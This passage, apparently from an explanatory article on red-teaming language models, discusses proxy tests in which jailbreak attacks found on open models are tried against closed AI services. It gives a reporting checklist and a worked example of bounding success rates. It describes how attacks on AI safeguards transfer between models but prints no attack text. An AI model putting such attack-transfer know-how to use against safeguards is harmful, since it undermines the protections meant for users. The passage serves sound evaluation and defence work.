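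Developers already give outsiders some access. The 2025 competition included several models before their release, and the UK and US government AI institutes helped judge it. After the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received the full data, so they can study how attacks transfer between closed models from different companies, which no developer can do with only its own share.

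### What a sound proxy test reports

A proxy test is most useful when readers can tell exactly which attacks failed and under what conditions. The table lists what a report should include to make this clear.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source models, and what they share with the target | Attacks from weak or unrelated models may fail for that reason alone |
| Number of separate searches, as well as attacks | A hundred attacks from two searches are not a hundred independent trials |
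| Success when repeated on the source | An unreliable attack says little when it fails elsewhere |
| Harmful answers without an attack | Some apparent transfer is ordinary compliance |
| Tries per request, the judge and a hand check of successes | Each can change the rate several-fold |
| Date, model version, and known filters and system prompt | The service may change after the test |
| Results of a direct attack, if there was one | It shows what the proxy may have missed |

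Suppose a team runs 20 separate searches on one open model, takes five attacks from each, and finds that all 100 fail on a closed service. If attacks from the same search succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, not 3%. The team could then report that probably fewer than about one in seven such searches would produce an attack that works on that version of the service, but it would have to add that it had not attacked the service directly.
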